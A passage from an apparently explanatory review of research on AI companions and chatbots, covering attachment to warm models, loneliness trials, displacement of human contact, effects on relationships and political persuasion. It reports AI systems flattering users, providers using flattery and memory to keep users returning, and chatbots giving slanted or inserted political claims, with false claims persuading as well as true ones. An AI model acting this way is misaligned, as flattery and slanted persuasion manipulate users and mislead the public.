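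Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may be ordinary sadness at something ending. Such sadness wouldn't explain why distress rose more steeply with warmer models, but this difference was only just statistically significant. The overall 6-point gap is firmer evidence that warmth increases attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people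 to the two studies. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, because surprisingly many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

Liking and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5, the moderately warm setting, and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine is off-putting. A provider that tones down a very effusive companion could make its users more attached, so it would have to measure attachment at the new setting instead of assuming that less warmth is safer.

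Participants who used warm models also became about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. A single session had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. Repeated use may therefore create some of the demand that a provider then cites as its reason for offering a companion.

### No measurable gain in health

Growing attachment would be less worrying if users' health also improved. Before and after the month, Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. They combined the answers into a score for emotional health, which mostly reflects mood and wellbeing, and one for social health, which reflects loneliness and contact with others.

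The warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so the trial probably didn't miss an important average effect over four weeks. People did feel slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this improvement shrank over the month.

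The choice of topic had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. So talking to an AI about their feelings for a month doesn't seem to have harmed people, but they may have missed out on a benefit. The comparison with people who had one session is between two studies, not between randomly assigned groups, and it's surprising that debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

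These participants were a cross-section of UK adults, most of whom were not in distress. Llama also represented a general-purpose assistant, not a system trained to give therapy.

### What a number needed to harm means

Averages can hide people who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
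|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They treat the last combination, in which people enjoy the AI less but are sadder to leave it, as a possible sign of dependency. They then calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must have an exposure for one more of them to show a given bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

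For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern, an increase in risk of about 4.35 percentage points. If a million people used a warm model, about 43,500 more of them would show the pattern than if they had used a cold one. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that the share rises from roughly 21% to 25%, so most people who show the pattern with a warm model would have shown it with a cold one too.

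The share was roughly 27% among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, compared with roughly 18% among those who discussed policy with a cold one. The difference is about 9.1 percentage points, or one more person in every 11.

Both figures are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a range of about zero to 87,000 per million for the first and about 29,000 to 153,000 per million for the second.

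Both numbers are based on a comparison with relationship-avoiding AI, so they don't show how many people a new companion would harm if the alternative were having no chatbot. The figure of 11 also combines the effects of changing the model's behaviour and changing the topic. A provider can make its model less warm, but it can't choose what a grieving user wants to talk about. For that user, the useful comparison would be between a warm and a cold model that both discuss grief, which isn't one of the three comparisons for which Kirk and colleagues calculated a number.

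It is better to treat the pattern as an early warning that a provider should follow up than as a diagnosis or a way to count people who are emotionally dependent. The classification depends on the direction of each change and not its size, so a participant whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would have the pattern. Kirk and colleagues also did not establish that people with the pattern were losing sleep, neglecting friends or unable to stop.

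### Voice, topic and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of similar length by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to nine groups, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked).

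In the first version of the paper, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so matching people by time spent compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which partly undoes the random assignment. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

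Journalists usually quote the finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a bad month might well talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less without the first causing the second. The associations were also small. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a companion.

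Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the trial as a whole. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

### Word games, a diary and a stranger

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a chatbot with a non-AI activity. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

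With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.45 standard deviations. A result of "no significant effect" is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or harm. That result is much less informative than Kirk and colleagues' narrow intervals, although the comparison with word games is more useful to someone deciding whether to have a companion at all.

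The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But the questions covered only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so the result could equally mean that the chatbot left them unsatisfied.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to think it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better on the separate social health questionnaire. This is a reason to be careful with testimonials, since people can sincerely believe a companion has improved their social life when a broader measure shows no difference.

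Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Only 22% of the Replika group had, compared with 62% of the group that played word games. Replika was evidently not very habit-forming for people assigned to use it, though it might be for people who seek it out.

Two other studies had more favourable results. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged one group to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day and told the other to use AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion ended with better emotional and general wellbeing than students without the app. This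 may show that companions work better when they are designed to improve wellbeing. But students given a new wellness app may expect to feel better, and comparing them with students who had no app can't separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the conversations.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to behave like a caring friend, and others wrote one sentence in a journal.

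According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, and by about 2% among those who used a chatbot called Sam and those who kept a journal. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain why loneliness fell less among its users.

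Li suspects that people also need to give support. The students responded with much less empathy to Sam than to a human partner, and Li thinks that looking after somebody makes people feel that they matter. A more practical explanation is that another first-year student can invite you to a party. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details to stay in touch.

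Petrova notes that each pair of human partners met briefly in person before they started, which gave them an advantage unrelated to texting. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. The trial is therefore good evidence that a university should introduce its new students to one another before buying them a chatbot, but weaker evidence about a housebound person who has nobody to text.

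### A year of ordinary use

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and 979 of the 2,149 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

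Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed. When they simply asked people how emotionally isolated they felt, an increase in chatbot use predicted more isolation four months later, and isolation predicted more chatbot use. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant loss of connection.

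The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first result appeared on both measures. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be responsible. Folk and Dunn did ask about events such as moving house and breaking up, but no survey can cover everything that might make a person lonely.

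PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues at Stanford analysed conversations from over 1,000 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a companion app. People with few social ties who used the app to make virtual friends tended to have poor wellbeing. Confiding in the chatbot was also associated with lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that confiding in other people tends to have the opposite effect. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", appealing but not nourishing.

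This comparison between users can't establish that confiding harmed them, because unhappy people have more to confide. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a little support to the idea that confiding is harmful, because the researchers chose who would talk about emotional matters, and those participants ended up worse off than the policy group. But the difference was tiny, and it was found with a general-purpose model.

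HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how researchers at Aalto University looked for causal effects by comparing Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people over time. The Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 active companion users, who often said they had turned to AI during grief or after a breakup. This makes the Reddit result harder to interpret. If someone downloads Replika the week after a funeral, grief could explain their darker posts, and comparing them with a similar user would account for this only if that user had suffered a similar loss.

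### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once it's clear what each group of researchers was in a position to find out.

| Study | Random assignment | Best suited to finding out whether |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Yes | a short chat brings relief |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, for warmth, topic and memory | a warmer AI is better or worse than a colder one |
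| Fang and colleagues | Yes, for voice and topic, but not for time spent | a different voice or topic changes the effects |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Yes | Replika does more than a harmless pastime |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | a chatbot can replace a friendly stranger |
| Folk and Dunn | No | heavier chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | some kinds of user are worse off than others |

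De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after a chat, while Li and colleagues asked about loneliness after two weeks. Both findings can be right, since Li's students also felt better after talking to the chatbot. A stranger may also be turning into a friend after two weeks of daily messages, whereas after fifteen minutes they are just someone pleasant to chat with.

Most trials also recruit people who weren't looking for a companion, and 72% of those in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a research chatbot can substitute for a companion app. They had 110 existing companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week, and from the third week the users began to see it much as they saw their own companions. Researchers could therefore run more realistic trials without data from Replika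 or Character.AI if they recruited people who already use such apps.

Some people can also be strongly affected even when the average effect is near zero. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped to prevent their suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to them without it. A trial with 80 people in each group would probably miss a benefit that rare, and would be just as likely to miss an equally rare serious harm.

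Morning Call, the invented phone service, couldn't use any of these studies to establish whether Peggy makes its subscribers less lonely. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's trial, told UBC News that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, but she hadn't tested this. The company could test it by randomly assigning willing subscribers to Peggy, a less affectionate version of Peggy, or a waiting list, and measuring their loneliness after six months and a year. The trial should also include a group that receives calls from people. De Freitas and colleagues mention a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned participants two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. If the human callers did better than the waiting list and Peggy didn't, the company would have good reason to hire callers.

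## Estimating the effects on relationships between people

An AI system can suit its user and still harm the people around them. Suppose a woman used to ring her mother to ask how long to roast a chicken, and now asks ChatGPT. She gets a quicker answer and may not feel any lonelier. Her mother gets fewer calls, but researchers running a trial of ChatGPT would miss this because they would survey only the daughter.

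Arguments about AI and society often treat four separate harms as one. AI may displace people, by taking up time they would have spent together or giving help they would have asked each other for. It may change whom they want to confide in. It may make them less skilled at dealing with other people, or less patient. And these effects may fall mostly on people who already have few friends, which would widen social inequality. Researchers have run experiments on displacement, confiding and patience, but the claims about lost skills and inequality still rest mostly on argument. Knox and colleagues include poorer human relationships among the harms they think AI companions could cause, and describe their proposed causal pathways as speculative.

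### Displacement of time and help

One way to find out whether AI displaces human contact is to take it away and see whether people talk to each other more. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day. The study randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. Asking the control group for a short break, rather than none, made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

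*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) quotes the study's lead author, Dora Zhao, on why the team had people stop using AI instead of giving it to them. Many earlier experiments had introduced chatbots to people who didn't use them, which can only show the early effects. Zhao's team wanted to know the effects of years of ordinary use.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. It could not detect use of other AI apps, such as Gemini on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it themselves. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

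The table gives the difference between the two groups in how much they changed, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions reported each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Not quite |
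| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | Not on average |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues report in their summary that time spent socialising increased significantly, which slightly overstates the result, because the average increase over the fortnight could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the groups grew day by day. The break had no detectable effect on mood or general wellbeing.

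Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. So AI may reduce contact between people without anyone forming a relationship with it. Someone who asks a colleague how to word an awkward email often hears about the colleague's weekend too, and loses that conversation by asking a chatbot instead. A provider would not prevent this loss by restricting its companion features.

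In principle, AI could also give people more time for their friends by finishing chores faster. But the people who gave it up worked no longer than the control group and saw more of others, so any time it had saved them doesn't seem to have gone into friendship.

It's less clear why the break worked. When asked afterwards how their social lives had changed, 42% of the two-week group described an improvement, 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% described something worse or mixed. About 19% had sought out more interaction. Only 8% explicitly mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which a break from almost any app might produce. People may have started asking each other for help again without noticing, but these answers don't show that this was the main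 reason the break worked.

The heaviest users did not gain the most from stopping, as we would expect if AI simply used up time. People who had held an account for longer gained more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of a person's routines over the years, though people who signed up early may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The result is good but not very strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations and found one of 0.10, with a range of about 0.01 to 0.19 by a rough calculation from the p-value. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and those who expected a digital detox to be good for them may have answered accordingly. More of the control group dropped out (26%, against 14%), probably because they could earn only $5.71 for complying, while the others could earn $80. Zhao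 and colleagues also departed from their preregistered analysis, though the planned method, adjusted for the dropouts, gave similar estimates.

Evidence on people who do use AI for company is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey, whether measured by intensity of use, companionship or confiding, spent less time with other people in person. A user one standard deviation above average in engagement spent about a sixth of a standard deviation less time than average with people. Users who spent less time with people also reported lower wellbeing.

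This fits displacement, but it would also fit a woman who moves to a new city, knows nobody and spends her evenings on Character.AI. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. By then they had lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because people had left the survey platform, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

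Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to a chatbot, the friend they would have talked to also loses a conversation. This applies to task use as well. Nobody's data include the people who lose out this way, such as a mother who gets fewer calls. By the same reasoning, Zhao's experiment may understate the benefit of the break, because each extra conversation a participant had was also one for somebody outside the trial.

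### What a tenth of a standard deviation means for a population

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is too small for most people to notice in themselves, but it can still matter across a population because it moves some people past a threshold.

Suppose loneliness follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a health service classes the loneliest 10% as severely lonely. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If everyone becomes lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.18 above the new average:

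share above the threshold = 1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.10) = 1 − Φ(1.18) ≈ 11.9%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The severely lonely group has grown from 10% to 11.9%, or by about 19,000 people in every million.

Zhao and colleagues express their effects in standard deviations of the participants' scores at the start, so their figure can be used directly in this formula. Giving up AI made people less lonely, so the threshold moves away from the average and the share falls from 10% to about 8.4%. With the range of 0.01 to 0.19, it could fall to anywhere between 9.8% and 7.1%. These estimates are for a paid fortnight without AI among people who already relied on it, and they don't show that taking up AI has the reverse effect.

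Many of the other numbers in this field don't fit the formula. Kirk and colleagues' 6-point difference in separation distress is on a scale of 0 to 100, so using it would first require dividing it by the standard deviation. Zhang's "sixth of a standard deviation" compares people who use chatbots different amounts, and doesn't estimate what would happen if one of them used chatbots more.

The formula also assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could instead come from one person in ten shifting by a full standard deviation, which would put a different number of people over the threshold and call for quite different safeguards.

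### Whom people want to confide in

Shi and colleagues think that using AI for support makes people more likely to use it again and less likely to turn to each other. They call this path dependence, a term from decision research for how early choices influence later ones.

Suppose a man's father has just gone into hospital. The man asks a chatbot what a word on the chart means, mentions that he is scared, and gets a kinder reply than he expected. He now thinks better of AI as a listener, so the next night he talks to it before he talks to his wife. The chatbot is never tired or distracted, as his wife sometimes is. After a month of this, talking to her about his father takes more effort than it used to, partly because she has missed most of the story. Shi and colleagues add that companies have a reason to encourage this, since flattery and memory can bring users back.

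Their main evidence comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, in which every participant used AI. At the start and the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

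The comparison between topics is more convincing than the headline figures, which might partly reflect the season. The researchers assigned topics at random, and the season was the same for everyone, so the personal conversations probably shifted the preferences.

It's harder to say by how much, because Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean percentages or percentage points. If 70% of a group preferred humans at the start, a fall of 10.3% would leave about 63%, while a fall of 10.3 percentage points would leave about 60%.

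These are also stated preferences, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who said they would prefer to talk to an AI may still call a relative when they get medical test results. The participants had just spent a month talking to an AI about personal issues for the study, which may have influenced their answers.

Path dependence also requires that going back to people become harder, as well as a change of preference. The trial didn't measure that, and other results give some reason to doubt it. Most people assigned to use Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial had stopped within a month of its end. Zhao's participants began seeing more people within days of losing AI, and were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after they could use it again, though few of them had been confiding in it. So there is decent evidence that personal conversations with AI make people more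 willing to have them, but not much yet that they make it harder to go back to people.

### Patience with other people

A sycophantic AI system usually won't tell you that you were wrong in a quarrel, though a friend might. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who get used to an AI system agreeing with them find talking to their friends less satisfying.

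In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that set out several points of view. They then thought about discussing it with somebody they would normally go to. Compared with people who had used the neutral AI, those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

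A longer trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic AI finished less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to treating the AI as equal to their friends and family when they wanted advice. This shift appeared early and then persisted, whereas with strong path dependence it should have kept growing.

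Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people. Participants saw their friends as often as before but enjoyed it a little less. The statistical analysis suggests this may be because satisfaction depended less on how well the AI understood participants than on how close it came to understanding them as well as the people in their lives did. Participants rated people 0.56 points higher than the neutral AI on how well understood they felt, but only 0.13 points higher than the sycophantic AI.

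The result needs to be replicated, because social satisfaction was one of several exploratory measures. Ibrahim and colleagues also deliberately chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as whether to end a friendship. The effect could be smaller for people who mostly bring minor complaints, such as late trains. Because the effect comes from sycophancy rather than from AI as such, a provider could reduce it by changing how the model responds, though users may not welcome the change. When 500 people tried all three response styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

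*Against frictionless AI* gives a reason to worry about feeling one has talked enough. It compares loneliness to hunger, an unpleasant signal that makes people do something useful, such as accept an invitation they would normally turn down. An AI that eases loneliness might therefore remove the motive to seek company without providing friends. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes experiments that suggest the same, but the participants were students reading imagined scenarios. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users, however, reported wanting company more in the first two weeks. The signal is also no use to someone who is housebound and has nobody to ring.

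### Social skills

Social deskilling is the loss of interpersonal skills through lack of practice, which is different from becoming less patient. Listening to a dull story, noticing that a friend has gone quiet and apologising properly all take practice, and nobody has to do any of them for a chatbot. NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, warns that overly agreeable AI may weaken empathy and perspective-taking.

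The experimental results are mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in their additional study of 1,099 people, one such conversation didn't increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking. Three weeks of sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility either.

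All of these are self-reported attitudes, which don't measure how skilled people are. A proper test would have people listen to a friend's bad news before and after six months with an AI companion, and ask the friend how it went each time. Until researchers have such results, deskilling is a reasonable conjecture. It is most plausible for teenagers, who are still learning these skills, and least plausible for older adults, who have had decades of practice.

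### Abuse and obedience

Many AI companions never object to how they are treated. A man can call his companion stupid every evening and get an apology each time, or train it to agree that his wishes come first. He may come to expect the same from a girlfriend or a waitress.

*Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) asserts that habits people form with language models spread into their other relationships. This is somewhat plausible because Reeves and Nass found that people treat computers socially without noticing, and someone who isn't aware of treating a chatbot as a person can't easily keep those habits out of their relationships with people.

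On the other hand, people are good at changing their manners to suit the company. They give orders to dogs and voice assistants or swear at printers, and are polite to their boss an hour later. Whether the way someone treats an AI companion carries over to other people probably depends on how sincerely they believe the relationship is real.

Applying a general claim about habits to abuse or subordination is conjecture. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by assigning people to a companion that either tolerates insults or objects to them, then observing how each group treats a slow human partner on a shared task. A provider doesn't need to wait for the result to decide that its companion shouldn't apologise for being insulted, because such apologies have few obvious benefits.

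### Dating, marriage and births

Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a finding that 21% of people who had chatted with an AI as a romantic partner said they preferred this to communicating with a real person. Everyone asked had chosen to try it, so many may already have been unhappy with dating.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% of Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship at the start, and being single didn't predict more intensive use or more companionship a year later. These results don't suggest that companion apps are mainly for single people. Among those still using chatbots, the share who described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI changed people's expectations of friends and relatives more than their expectations of romantic partners. If AI competes with human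 relationships, it may compete with friendships first.

The claim that AI companions will reduce marriages or births assumes that users will date less because of them, that the relationships they miss would have lasted, and that they won't make up for those relationships later. Trials lasting a few weeks can't test any of these assumptions. National statistics won't settle the question either, because birth rates in many rich countries were already falling before ChatGPT existed. Until a study has followed users and similar non-users for a decade or so, any estimate of how many marriages or births AI companions have prevented will be a guess.

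### Who gets practice and who gets a substitute

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) that the same companion could be good for people with plenty of friends and bad for people with none. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they expect well-connected people to use a companion to supplement their relationships, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation. People who are isolated, or who can't get mental health care, are more likely to use it in place of other people. They then get less practice, lose some of their social skills and find it harder to make friends, which widens the gap between them and well-connected people.

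The argument has a precedent in research on early internet use. As SmarterArticles recounts, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they went back to the same households, most of the harm had faded. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. Kraut's team called this "rich get richer". Unlike AI companions, though, chat rooms in the 1990s connected users with other people.

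The Singapore paper is a framework built on existing studies, and the evidence for its two halves is uneven. There is good reason to think isolated people rely more on AI companions. Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it, and in Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use.

It's much less certain that the same amount of use harms isolated people more. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, people with weaker social networks did not shift further towards AI for advice than anyone else. This counts against the idea that weak ties make a person more susceptible to each conversation. But the researchers gave everyone the same number of sessions, and inequality could still come from isolated people choosing to have far more of them.

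*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* sets out an argument for the opposite result, a "social compensation" account in which a conversational partner matters most to people who have few others. Both accounts could be true at different times. An AI companion might help an isolated man more than his sociable neighbour this week, but leave him further behind in five years if he stops looking for anyone else.

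A provider therefore can't rely on the average change across its users. If half see more of their friends and half see less, the average may be zero even though the people with the least company lose what they had. Morning Call, the invented phone service, should report its results separately for subscribers who had weekly visitors when they joined and for those who had none.

### Rehearsal and reconnection

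AI could also bring people together. Aalto University's interviews with companion users, published in *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026), suggest that companions gave people emotional validation and a place for "social rehearsal", alongside risks of over-reliance and withdrawal. AIBM's *Synthetic companions, real risks*, which calls for evidence before companions spread further, describes a possible benefit for boys and young men. Around a third of them have no adult man to turn to for help with schoolwork or relationships, and a companion could respond without judging them during a social crisis.

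Zhao and colleagues would prefer AI assistants that support contact between people, and don't recommend that people give up AI for good. They cite research on conversations between people, in which AI helped those with opposing views find common ground and helped volunteers respond to each other with more empathy.

Rehearsing a conversation with an AI is different, because it helps a relationship only if the real conversation follows. Someone who hasn't spoken to his brother for two years might practise the call with a chatbot and then pick up the phone. Or he might feel so much better after practising that he never rings, as Ibrahim's result about having talked enough gives reason to fear. He could honestly say the practice was helpful in either case, so asking him won't distinguish the two. A trial would have to assign some people to rehearse with the AI and others to write down what they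 want to say, then count how many in each group made the call. It should also ask the brothers for their accounts.

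## Estimating the effects on public opinion and power

People form many of their opinions by talking to each other. A woman who hears at Sunday lunch that her brother has lost his disability benefit may vote differently afterwards. Nobody coordinates such conversations, so they push opinion in many directions. A provider whose AI companion has five million users could push all of those users' opinions in the same direction with one update.

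### Reduced human social influence

Knox and colleagues use the term "reduced human social influence" for a decline in the share of influence on people that comes from other people rather than AI systems. This includes indirect influence. If the woman stays at home with her AI companion, she misses what her brother would have told her, including what he had heard from his neighbours. If her brother has a companion too, some of what he says at lunch may have come from an AI.

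Knox and colleagues suggest several consequences. Norms may stop changing, because people change their norms partly under pressure from each other. People may become less aware of others' suffering, and so less inclined to relieve it. Whoever controls the companions could manipulate many users in a coordinated way. People may become more alike if companions give everyone similar advice. A journalist who let ChatGPT make her decisions for a week found that it steered her towards common choices.

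Companions could also make people more eccentric, by agreeing with odd beliefs that a friend would have questioned. Knox and colleagues doubt that these opposite effects would cancel out. That seems right, because companions could lead many users to buy the same products while making each user more confident in their own theory about the moon landings.

All of this is conjecture. Frozen norms seem the least likely consequence, because providers release new models so often that they could shift norms as easily as preserve them. Coordinated manipulation seems more plausible, because general-purpose assistants have already given slanted answers about politics. Knox and colleagues report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents the status of Taiwan, and that an instruction to xAI's model Grok restricted what it said about Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk. *Eight weeks of stealth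 AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. These cases show that a chatbot's political answers can change for all its users at once, but they don't show that the users' opinions changed as a result.

### Whether rapport makes AI more persuasive

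An AI companion might persuade people because they like and trust it, or simply because it gives them a lot of information. Providers should worry about warmth if rapport has the larger effect, but more about accuracy and who writes the model's instructions if information does.

In the largest experiments, AI models changed opinions most when told to supply information. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Models told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and swaps personal stories, were less persuasive than either group. Tailoring the arguments to each participant added only about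 0.4 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Debaters who then practised against the AI were still less persuasive than it was. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short as theirs, sent at their pace, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This restriction also made participants feel less understood, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of information from that of rapport. But the restriction lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments nearly twice as much as it lowered their sense of being understood. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

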